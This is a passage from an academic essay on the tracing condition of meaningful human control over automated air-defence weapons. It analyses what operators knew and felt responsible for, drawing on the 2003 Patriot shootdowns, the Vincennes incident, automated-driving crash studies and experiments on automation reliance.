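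People who apply the condition to weapons often have a third idea in mind, that responsibility passes from the operator to an upstream agent. If someone secretly drugs a driver's tea, responsibility for the crash traces back to that person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite Bernard Williams's thought experiment in which a captain tells a man named Jim that all the prisoners will be shot unless he chooses one to be shot. According to the philosopher Frances Kamm, responsibility for the death traces back to the captain, who created the choice.

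Jim's case shows that the condition, as worded, does not identify who is to blame. Jim knows what will happen if he chooses a prisoner, and he can see that others may judge him for it. He seems to meet both parts, yet on Kamm's view the captain is responsible. The operator of the invented battery is in a similar position when IFF degrades and there is no time to check each track. Approving every "hostile" label would kill friendly crews, and refusing every one would let the attackers through. Even if the operator understood this perfectly, it would still seem unfair to hold them responsible for the friendly aircraft if someone else's placement of the radar had left too little time. The comparison isn't exact, because the captain is threatening murder and the planner may only have chosen a poor site for the radar. But it suggests that meeting both parts is not enough to make someone responsible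 for a choice between bad options that others set up.

"The engagement traces to the operator" could therefore mean that the operator failed earlier, that the operator is responsible for what the weapon does, or that nobody higher up is responsible. An inquiry might have good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

### The duty to check in advance

Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems that coordinate with dangerously close aircraft and steer the plane away from them. In a split-second emergency, the pilot defers to the system by default. The pilot can override it, and there are policies for when this is justified, such as when the other plane's pilot is obviously overriding their own system. What if the pilot ought to act but the system makes it impossible?

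In earlier work, van den Hoven answered that pilots have a duty, before they take off, to check whether the environment they are about to enter will let them do what they ought to do, or to have someone else inspect it for them. A pilot who could have checked but didn't may be responsible for the collision, even though he could do nothing about it when it happened. His failure to check plays the same role as the drunk driver's drinking.

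No pilot can check everything, so pilots rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrators. If one of these people fails and the pilot is not at fault, responsibility may trace back to whoever failed. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, anyone who operates or helps to deploy such a system has a duty to check, and designers have a matching duty not to make checking impossible or unduly difficult.

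Before a shift, a battery's operator could ask whether IFF is working, which mode the weapon is in, when the commander last updated the firing zones, and how many seconds usually pass between a label and the last moment to launch. The last question is the most revealing because an operator who learns that there are 20 seconds for a check that takes 30 knows before any aircraft appears that the job cannot be done as described.

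But unlike a pilot, who can usually refuse to take off, a soldier who isn't satisfied with a missile battery can report the problem and will probably still have to operate it. If the battalion ignores the report, the operator has done their duty, and responsibility for what follows shifts toward whoever received the report. Checking also doesn't help with faults that nobody could be expected to ask about. Calvert, Johnsen and George mention the Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots didn't know that their aircraft had a new automatic control system, so even the most conscientious of them would not have asked how it could fail. An operator who isn't told about a software update is in much the same situation.

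Baum and colleagues describe a form of responsibility that is less demanding in that it does not require fault. They argue that someone who sets an AI agent's rules in advance is answerable for what it does because they had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. On their view, a commander who checked everything and still lost a friendly aircraft would owe an explanation but would not deserve blame. This account fits the commander well, because the commander had days to redraw the zone. It fits the operator only to the extent that the operator also had a chance to take precautions. An operator assigned to the console that morning may only have been able to ask a few questions at the handover.

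### Understanding and being in a position to understand

Both parts of the condition include the phrase "understands or is in the position to understand", and it matters a great deal for the knowledge part. On the Vincennes, the air-warfare officer wrongly believed that Flight 655 was descending. He could have read the correct altitude by glancing at his own console, so it is natural to say he was in a position to understand what was happening, although he was also in the middle of a gun battle.

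The weaker alternative is worth including because, if only actual understanding counted, a commander could avoid responsibility by refusing to read the manual. The duty to check in advance also makes people responsible for what they should have found out.

But the weaker alternative would be far too easy to meet if it required only access to information. Most facts about a weapon are written down somewhere, so anybody with access to the battalion's files would be in a position to understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven evidently require more. In their example of the programmer and the commander, the commander overestimates the system because of insufficient training or experience, and they conclude that the commander fails the condition, even though the commander could presumably have asked for the manual. Being in a position to understand must therefore include having the training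 to make sense of the information, enough time to use it, and some reason to look.

Which alternative is appropriate also depends on what the condition is for. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say it should ensure that there are always people able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, which is much more than finding someone to blame after an accident. Only actual understanding is of much use for prevention, because someone who could have understood the weapon but never did is unlikely to prevent them. It can be enough for blame that the person could and should have understood the weapon.

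The distinction also matters when the condition is applied to car crashes. In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) assessed each of the people involved in three accidents: a Tesla that drove into a lorry in Florida in 2016, an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California the same year. The drivers should have known that others might hold them responsible, but they did not meet the knowledge part. The designers knew what the cars could and couldn't do, but did not seem to appreciate that they might be to blame for accidents. Nobody met both parts, so Calvert and colleagues conclude that there was a gap in control.

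Its evidence about the designers is fairly weak. It notes that many companies had used disclaimers to shield themselves, but a company's lawyers can write a disclaimer while its engineers still feel responsible for the braking software. Even if the engineers did not feel responsible, it is hard to believe that they were not in a position to understand that others might blame them. If the weaker alternative is enough, some of the designers probably met both parts of the tracing condition, and the gap disappears.

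The verdict on the drivers depends on a broader reading of the knowledge part, which in this paper and the one by Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues covers practical skill (know-how) as well as knowledge of how the system works (know-that). The drivers fell short on skill. Calvert and his co-authors cite extensive research showing that people who only monitor an automated car lose track of the situation and react late. In the Arizona crash, the car detected the pedestrian six seconds before the collision and determined 1.3 seconds before it that braking was necessary. However, its emergency braking was disabled, and it was not designed to alert the driver.

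Skill matters, because an operator who knows the theory but cannot read the display does not understand the weapon in any useful sense. But if "skill" includes being able to intervene in time, then every operator who has too few seconds fails the knowledge part, no matter how well they understand the weapon. *How to ensure control of cooperative vehicle and truck platoons* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2021) explains that the lead truck in a platoon largely determines how the others move, while the following drivers have to monitor their trucks with little or no operational control. A following driver might understand the system thoroughly and still be unable to do anything. This is more accurately described as a failure of tracking, because the system does not respond to the driver. The same is true for a weapon operator who has run out of time.

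### General and particular understanding

An operator can know how a weapon tends to behave and fail without knowing what it is doing in a particular engagement. The operator of the invented battery might have an excellent general understanding of the system, knowing that about two-thirds of the "hostile" labels are wrong when IFF is degraded, and still not know whether the track now on the screen is mislabelled. An operator who recognises a friendly pilot's voice on the radio may have the particular understanding that matters most, while knowing almost nothing about the software.

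The text of the condition points both ways. It speaks of the system's capabilities and the *possible* effects of its use, which suggests general understanding. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that every action of the system should be traceable to someone's understanding. For engagements e, this can be written:

∀e ∃x (K(x, e) ∧ M(x, e))

Each engagement must have someone who meets both parts of the condition with respect to it. If general understanding is enough, one well-informed designer or commander could be that person for every engagement the weapon carries out. If the condition requires particular understanding, each engagement needs someone who knows what is happening in it, and in a fight that lasts seconds that can hardly be anyone but the crew.

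Some knowledge is more specific than what a manual contains but less specific than information about a single track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven repeat a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in the particular battlespace and whether the enemy could tamper with it. These questions are about a particular place and period. Knowing which mode is active is another example. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users and found that how well tracing worked depended partly on whether the driver was using Autopilot or the more ambitious Full Self-Driving Beta. It also varied with the drivers' confidence and how consistently they followed the safety instructions.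 Similarly, a crew that knows how Patriot behaves in semi-automatic mode may be quite wrong about what it will do in automatic mode.

Fischer and Ravizza's coin-tosser chose to rely on the coin and is responsible without knowing how it will land. The example seems to support the view that general understanding is enough, but at a battery it best fits whoever decided to rely on the weapon in these conditions, usually the commander. The operator did not make that choice and is there to judge particular targets, which takes more than general understanding. So it seems right to expect different kinds of understanding from different people. A commander who knows how the weapon fails can fairly answer for the decision to use it. An operator should be blamed for approving a wrong target only if it can be shown that the operator knew, or could have found out in time, that something was wrong with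 that target.

The two ambiguities combine to give four versions of the knowledge part. The table applies each of them to an operator.

| | General understanding | Particular understanding |
|---|---|---|
| **Actually understands** | Passes if training covered how the weapon fails as well as how to work it | Passes only if the operator has identified the aircraft correctly before the last moment to launch |
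| **Is in a position to understand** | Passes if the training and information were available, even if the operator ignored them | Passes if the evidence was within reach and there was time to use it |

A well-trained operator of the invented battery passes both versions that require general understanding, but fails both versions that require particular understanding when IFF is degraded, because the only reliable check takes ten seconds too long. The air-warfare officer on the Vincennes failed the version that requires actual, particular understanding, but arguably passed the one that requires only being in a position to have it. This last version is the most useful for judging whether an operator is to blame for a particular shot, because it distinguishes operators who had no chance to find out from those who didn't look. People can still disagree about how much stress and distraction reduce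 what an operator is in a position to notice.

These verdicts concern only the knowledge part. An operator who passes must still meet the moral-awareness part to satisfy the condition.

### Scoring the condition

The discussion so far has treated each part as something a person either meets or doesn't. Researchers on automated driving, most of them at Delft University of Technology, treat both as matters of degree. Calvert, Heikoop and colleagues (2019), in *A human centric framework for the analysis of automated driving systems*, divided the car and driver into components so that engineers could trace human control through them. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues describe a scoring method, which they credit to work by Calvert's group from the same period and call the evaluation cascade. It has four steps:

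1. how far anyone exerts operational control over the system
2. how far a human is involved
3. how well that person can understand and use the system
4. how well that person can understand their moral responsibility for it

The evaluator scores each person from 0 to 5 at each step. The system's score for the step is the highest individual score, on the reasoning that one person who performs perfectly may be enough to guarantee control. The evaluator then carries forward either this score or the result from the previous step, whichever is lower. The result after the fourth step is the final score.

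In their worked case, a car that can switch between manual and automated driving, the four steps scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, so the final score was 2 out of 5. Each step can only lower the result, so the final score is the lowest of the four, regardless of their order. Taking the steps in order shows where the result falls furthest, in this case at understanding the system. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that only humans can earn the points for operational control, but in the worked case the automated system seems to earn them. This ambiguity would matter a lot for a weapon in automatic mode, because later steps could not raise a low score at the first step.

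The table below applies the method to the invented battery in semi-automatic mode, with IFF degraded. The scores are illustrative. The designer knows how the software fails but considers its use the army's responsibility. The trainer knows roughly how it fails and feels responsible only for the course. The commander accepts full responsibility but doesn't realise how many labels are wrong. The operator, who approves each shot, has learned to trust the labels and expects to take the blame if one is wrong.

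| | Operational control | Human involvement | Understands and can use the weapon | Understands own moral responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Trainer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Commander | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Operator | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Highest score** | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| **Result carried down** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The battery's fairly high score, 4 out of 5, draws on the designer's 4 for understanding the weapon and the commander's 5 for moral responsibility. Because the method uses the best score at each step regardless of whose it is, the result shows only that each part is met by someone, which is a weaker claim than that one person meets both.

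To measure the tracing condition itself, one takes the lower of each person's last two scores and then the highest of these results. The designer gets 1, the trainer 2, the commander 2 and the operator 1, so the highest is 2. The battery as a whole also gets 2, because the first two steps scored higher. The published method can never give a lower result than this stricter one, because nobody's weaker score can exceed the best score at either step. The two methods agree if the same person is best at both steps, but they can differ widely if one person has the knowledge and another has the sense of responsibility.

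Suppose a much better training course raises the operator's understanding of the weapon from 1 to 4. The stricter score doubles, from 2 to 4, because one person now both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it. The published score stays at 4, so an army that relied on it would see no benefit from the course.

Any such score also depends on the judgement of whoever assigns the numbers. In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, most of the experts consulted thought the cascade was a valuable way to quantify tracing, and none knew of a better one. Some said it misses aspects of tracing, and most thought that how to apply it depends on context. One said a person should still decide whether the condition is met, using the score as an indication.

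Researchers can also get numbers by asking the people in control. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), drivers in a simulator answered seven questions on a scale of 1 to 10 after each trial with automation, including whether they felt they had sufficient control. Such answers help show how a system feels to use, but they are less useful for assessing the knowledge part, because an operator who wrongly trusts the "hostile" labels would probably report having plenty of control.

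## Does the operator understand the weapon?

Some of the best evidence on whether engagement operators meet the knowledge part of the tracing condition comes from the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, which killed three aircrew. In the first, the Patriot crew seem not to have known how easily their system could mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. In the second, the soldiers knew that the system produced false missile tracks but did not recognise that this track was false. The loss of American jets over Kuwait in March 2026 cannot yet be used as a third case. Many people blamed a Patriot, but New Lines Magazine noted that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet and that the investigation was still under way.

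### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar emissions, coming straight at them. They queried it by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no reply and fired, killing both of the Tornado's crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's inquiry, confirms that the Patriot crew followed their rules of engagement.

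Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they fly. Its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, so they were very broad, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. A reply to the encrypted IFF signal would have prevented the mistake, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery could not try the simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded. (A power failure might have silenced that reply as well.)

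The crew also had poor information about what else was in the air. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Published figures for how long the crew had vary. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives less than ten seconds from detection to impact, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to impact. The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The three-minute figure may be compatible with this because it covers a longer period, but the ten-second figure is not. According to FlightGlobal, the Patriot hit the Tornado 25 km away, so even if the crew had decided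 instantly, the interceptor would have had to average more than 2.5 km per second to reach it within ten seconds.

The difference between ten seconds and a minute matters because the inquiry found that, if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew needed only a reason to wait, even if they could not identify the track, but their training discouraged waiting. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had trained on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's own weapons or to identifying false alarms. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained, were monitoring up to 50 tracks, and had successfully engaged an Iraqi missile the day before, which probably did not make them more sceptical.

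This looks mainly like a failure of general understanding. The crew did not know that the aircraft on the screen was a Tornado, but they also seem to have had little idea that a friendly jet with a failed transponder could look like this. Without that knowledge, more time to decide might not have helped much.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a second look at each engagement. Ten days later, this precaution contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready. In Hawley's view, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot, under pressure, what the order would do.

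The soldiers involved had good reason to distrust their displays. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes false missile tracks appearing repeatedly on the battalion's screens. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations centre and shouted at the crew not to shoot. Soldiers told Riggs they had just nearly shot down a Navy F-18. One officer was writing daily reports about the false tracks, and the battalion commander demanded an explanation from Raytheon.

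Riggs had left by the night of the shootdown and relies on unnamed Army sources for what happened. They say the crew of Echo Battery, which fired, saw a highly credible symbol on their screen, unlike any false track they had seen before. Several batteries appeared to be tracking the missile, and the system showed it coming down on Echo Battery itself. Pressing a tab would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could check.

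So the crew had some general understanding of the fault but lacked particular understanding. The apparent agreement between several batteries made particular understanding harder to gain. Agreement is normally a good reason to believe a track, but it is much weaker evidence if the batteries share a fault or pass the same error to one another.

It is unclear whether checking the speed would have saved the pilot. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that the battery had mistaken the jet itself for a missile. If so, the jet's speed would probably have shown that it was not a missile. But Hawley says that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile, and that the interceptor found the F/A-18 when it searched for one. The false track might have shown a missile's speed. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were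 working, so it is hard to tell which account is right.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| What the display showed | An anti-radiation missile heading for the battery | A ballistic missile heading for the battery |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Seconds, according to Riggs's sources |
| Preparation for false tracks | Training had not focused on false alarms | The battalion had seen them for weeks |
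| What the crew mainly lacked | General understanding | Particular understanding |

The tactical director's error is hard to classify as a failure of either general or particular understanding, because knowing which mode the batteries are in falls between the two.

### What other people already knew

Other people knew about several of these faults before the war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to fix it properly. A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

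Hawley had given a more general warning in 1992. After reading the research on people and automation, he urged Patriot's system and training developers to be cautious about automatic mode, and wrote a paper supporting his argument. He says he did not persuade them. After the shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

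Crews could also have misjudged the weapon even if everything they heard about its accuracy was true, because friendly aircraft outnumbered hostile missiles far more heavily than in the invented battery. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days that the Defense Science Board examined, and Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine and mistaken one friendly sortie in 4,500 for a missile, it would have been right about 99.98% of the friendly sorties, but about half of its missile alarms would have been false. The real rate of false alarms is unknown, but Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements.

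### Why supervising automation is hard to learn

Hawley doubts that better training would solve most of this. He writes that he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon.

People usually learn how a weapon system behaves by directing engagements by hand, and automation takes away that practice. A supervisor who mostly watches the system gradually becomes less familiar with it, and is then slower to notice problems and take over. Uneventful hours also make people less watchful, and a long run of correct results makes checking seem pointless. Yet the supervisor needs to know more than the manual operator did, because intervening at the right moment requires some understanding of how the software reaches its decisions.

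Simulators are of limited help because the situations in which a person most needs to intervene are also the hardest to reproduce. Riggs heard Raytheon's trainer explain that he could not get the Patriot system to replicate the false tracks for training, so soldiers in the battalion in Kuwait had to learn to recognise them during live operations.

In Hawley's account, the Army made matters worse after the 1991 Gulf War by cutting training and staffing Patriot with less experienced crews. Its own inquiry after the 2003 shootdowns criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. A crew could qualify by carrying out procedures correctly, which shows that they can operate the weapon but not that they know when to doubt it. The Army later taught trainees to question Patriot's classifications, but when Hawley wrote in 2017, training was not much longer and operators still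 moved on before becoming really proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

Much of this is the judgement of one specialist, Hawley, who had been warning about the problem for years and so had some stake in being right. He claims only that his field can predict the kinds of error automation will produce, not when or how often they will happen. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system, which supports a central part of his account.

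Bode and Watts find similar problems in other countries' weapons. In January 2020 an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. According to Iranian officials, the battery had been warned of incoming cruise missiles, and its operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data and tried but failed to reach superiors for permission to fire. The Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, killing 298, was apparently operating without the separate command and radar vehicles that normally accompany it. However well they knew the weapon, neither crew would have had much information to correct a mistaken first impression. There is much less evidence about what these crews knew than there is for Patriot, so it is difficult to conclude more.

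Bode and Watts conclude that an operator needs three things for meaningful control. The first is a working understanding of how the weapon selects targets, including its known weaknesses, which is a form of general understanding. The second is enough understanding of the situation, which is closer to particular understanding. The third is the capacity to scrutinise the machine's recommendations, which depends partly on knowledge but also on time and an independent source of information. They argue that current practice gives operators a role that is minimal yet impossibly complex. This seems right for the F/A-18 but rather too strong for the Tornado, where waiting would probably have been enough.

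### Experiments on spotting an AI's mistakes

In research on how people work with AI, a user's mental model is their grasp of a system's strengths, weaknesses and likely errors. One way to test it is to ask people to predict how well the system will do. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that rewarded people for estimating an AI's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions. The recent experiments closest to an operator's job test understanding less directly, by measuring whether people follow wrong advice.

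Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the decision of a simulated face-recognition system, and could then change their answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time (72 of the 78 pairs). Its advice improved their accuracy overall, and the improvement was largest at the 2-second limit. But although participants knew how often the system failed, they had trouble telling when it was wrong, and its wrong advice made them less accurate at all three time limits.

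Going along with the system was reasonable. People typically make errors on 20% to 30% of such comparisons, so a participant who cannot spot the system's errors will usually do best by agreeing with it every time, including the six times it is wrong. The participants were less accurate on average than the system alone. This is a problem for the knowledge part, because it suggests that accurate general understanding can be a good reason to stop judging individual cases. The task was harder than working at a console in one respect, since the photographs had disappeared before the advice arrived. An earlier version with easier photographs found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

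Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, used a more military task. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst.

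The cadets switched answers in 6.5% of cases and the public in 11.6%. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when told that the adviser had been extensively tested than when told that testing was still going on (8.5% against 4.6%), but this made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help.

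This is encouraging, but it is mostly evidence about general understanding. The researchers varied the correctness of the advice separately from the description of its testing, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more reliable. The cadets responded sensibly to what they were told about the adviser, but this doesn't show that they noticed its mistakes. An army that oversold a weapon could mislead people who reason this way. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77% of the practice aircraft right against the public's 52%, so they had less reason to change their answers.

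Other studies suggest why people miss errors they could have caught. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's annotations. They corrected fewer mistakes when correcting took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) recorded brain activity while people identified targets from a simulated drone, with an AI that sometimes misled them. People who followed the bad advice showed much weaker signs of noticing a conflict, even though the visual part of the brain still carried a signal of the right answer. If this is correct, some operators may see evidence that a label is wrong without ever weighing it against the label, though that is a lot to infer from brain waves.

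Tiredness may make this worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* found that tired participants in an undersea threat-detection task became more confident in their false alarms. Both Patriot shootdowns happened between midnight and 3 a.m., although the British inquiry did not list fatigue among the causes.

### Crews that held fire

The best evidence that operators can understand these weapons comes from the same battalion that shot down the F/A-18. About 100 miles south of Echo Battery, the crew of Alpha Battery saw another F/A-18 from the same flight turn into a ballistic missile on their screen. According to Riggs's sources, they had orders to launch, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, Echo Battery's screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with battalion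 headquarters and had authority to shoot, but its officers did not trust the system and held fire. The sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

The two decisions required different kinds of understanding. Alpha's officers knew that a missile symbol might be wrong, and used the data to judge this particular track. They seem to have met even the most demanding version of the knowledge part, which requires actual and particular understanding. They also had more time, because they were further to the rear. Echo's officers apparently decided to distrust the system as a whole. That decision was right that day, but if one of the 15 tracks had been a real missile, the same policy would have let it through.

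USS Sides is a similar example at sea. Bode and Watts point out that its captain judged Flight 655 to be no threat using the same radar data as the Vincennes, which the two ships shared over a data link. The Sides did not have Aegis, so he evidently did not need a more advanced display to reach the right answer. But the captain of the Vincennes had a much harder decision because he was in the middle of a gun battle.

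Experiments may also make operators look worse than they are. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found people over-relying on automated advice and four that did not. All four that did not had experts doing tasks that matched their work. In the other nine, over-reliance was much weaker where experts did realistic tasks. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about Patriot crews from people matching faces online for a small payment, but it is less reassuring about a newly trained crew in their first war.

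It is also unclear how long operators stay sceptical of a system after it fails. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found that drivers in a simulator lost some trust in an automated car immediately after it failed, but later recovered that trust fully. Echo's officers held fire one day after their battery had killed a Navy pilot. They might have been less sceptical after six months without an incident.

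Another defence of the operator's role relies on the wording of the tracing condition, under which being in a position to understand is enough. On this view, Patriot crews did not have to know about the false tracks or the IFF failures as long as they could have found out. They had access to experienced colleagues, the manufacturer's representatives and records of earlier exercises, and a professional soldier in charge of such a dangerous weapon should be expected to ask.

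I think this argument is good where the answers were available. It probably covers the tactical director, who could have confirmed which mode the batteries were in. It is much weaker for the false tracks, because the battalion's officers reported them every day and pressed Raytheon to explain them, but still had no reliable way to tell a false track from a real one. The Tornado crew were in an even worse position, since nothing in their training had prompted them to ask, and they did not have their own communications equipment. The people best placed to learn about the faults were those who had seen the exercise results, the reports from Jordan or Hawley's warnings.

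### Classifications that nobody can explain

After the Tornado was lost, investigators found that the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, so a descending aircraft without a working IFF transponder could meet them. Someone could have explained this to the crew beforehand in a sentence. Such a short explanation may not be possible for a classifier that has learned from examples, such as a neural network. Its designers know how they trained it and how it performed in tests, but they may not know which features led it to classify a track as a missile.

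General understanding is still possible, but it has to come from testing. A crew could learn that the classifier makes more mistakes during jamming or when aircraft approach at low altitude, even if nobody knows why. But tests cover only the conditions that somebody thought to include, and an enemy has good reason to create others.

The operator's loss of particular understanding may be smaller than it seems. Nobody at a Patriot console has time to work out how the software produced a label, even if it follows rules that a person could read. The officers at Alpha Battery checked the label against the flight data, and they could have done the same with a label from a neural network. That check is much harder if the network also produces or filters the other information on the screen, because the operator then has nothing independent to compare the label with.

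A classifier can also output a confidence score with each label. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, a face-recognition network gave each pair of photographs a similarity score and counted scores of 0.4 or higher as matches. To simulate mistakes, the researchers chose pairs with scores near that threshold, where one would expect a real system to make errors. Showing operators such scores might help them decide which labels to check. But a confidence score comes from the same process as the label, so a network that relies on the wrong feature, like the one that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow, may give its mistakes high scores.

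The philosopher S. Kate Devitt argues in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) that meaningful human control requires operators to know that the weapon is reliable and suited to its context. One example is a drone that normally confirms a target by several independent means. If it loses its communications and has only its own camera and software left, there may no longer be enough justification for an attack, and the drone may have to withdraw. The battery that shot down the Tornado was in a comparable position, with no data link and no codes for the unencrypted IFF signal, but its rules still allowed it to fire in self-defence.

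On this approach, an operator can have good grounds for accepting a label without knowing how the classifier produced it, just as most people can rely on a thermometer without knowing how it works. But the operator does need grounds for thinking the classifier is reliable in the current conditions. If the designers have not tested it in similar conditions, nobody knows whether it is reliable there, so the operator cannot find out by studying harder or asking better questions.

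## Does the operator see the outcome as their own responsibility?

An operator may be quite sure who will have to explain a classifier's mistakes without being able to find out how reliable the classifier is. Whether this certainty satisfies the moral-awareness part of the tracing condition depends on what "awareness" means.

### Expecting blame, feeling responsible and seeing that blame would be fair

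An operator might meet the moral-awareness part by expecting blame, by feeling responsible, or by being in a position to see that blame would be legitimate. An operator can do one of these without the others. Suppose the invented battery destroys a friendly helicopter. One operator expects a reprimand, because the last two people to make a mistake got one, but thinks the software was at fault and feels no guilt. A second feels guilty for months, although nobody could have recognised the helicopter in the time available. A third ignored a clear radio call from the pilot, feels nothing, and expects the unit to cover it up. Only the third operator was in a position to see that blame would be legitimate.

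The official wording concerns "legitimate moral reactions" and requires only that the operator be in a position to understand, so an operator who has never thought about the matter can pass. Fischer and Ravizza also ask that this understanding rest on appropriate evidence. An operator whose only evidence is that armies tend to reprimand whoever is at the console has good reason to expect blame, but no reason yet to think it fair.

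Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also rely on felt responsibility when they discuss commanders. They warn that dependence on computers can reduce people's sense of responsibility, and conclude that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if commanders "do not perceive the ownership of these actions", however strict their legal duties. But a commander who knows about those duties can surely see that others may fairly blame them. Such a commander fails the condition only if it also requires a certain attitude. Elsewhere in the same discussion, the requirement is closer to expected blame, since they ask for someone who is aware that the machine's behaviour "will be attributed to them".

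The shift to felt responsibility is understandable, because the condition is meant to ensure that somebody is motivated to prevent bad outcomes, and people are more likely to act on a responsibility they feel. Evidence about felt responsibility therefore matters for prevention, even if it does not settle who is to blame.

### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people distance themselves morally from what they do. Part of the argument is about physical and emotional distance. Cummings reports that in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 70% of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35% refused when the person was out of sight.

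Cummings also argues that people can treat the computer as an agent. Airline pilots ask of their automation, "What is it doing?", and in interviews, 29 computer science students tended to hold computers at least partly responsible for errors. People also feel less responsible for a task when they share it with a group, and Cummings thinks the computer may come to act as another member of the group. For example, APACHE, a program that helps hospitals judge when further treatment is futile, could allow staff to feel that the computer had decided to turn off a patient's life support.

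This argument is mainly conceptual. Cummings mentions the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns as cases of poor display design, but offers no evidence that either crew felt less responsible because of the machine. The point about distance only partly applies to air defence. Operators never see the people in the aircraft, but they often believe that a missile is coming straight at them, so they are much less detached than someone planning a cruise missile strike from a thousand miles away. The worry that operators will shift responsibility to the machine is more plausible, since a Patriot operator in automatic mode can truthfully say that the system fired.

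People may even involve a machine in order to feel less responsible. In a civilian experiment on sharing money, *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, participants who involved an AI in the decision gave significantly less to the other person. Those who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. At a battery, the commander who chooses automatic mode has more opportunity to use the machine this way than the operator, for whom the mode has already been chosen.

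### Experiments on the sense of agency

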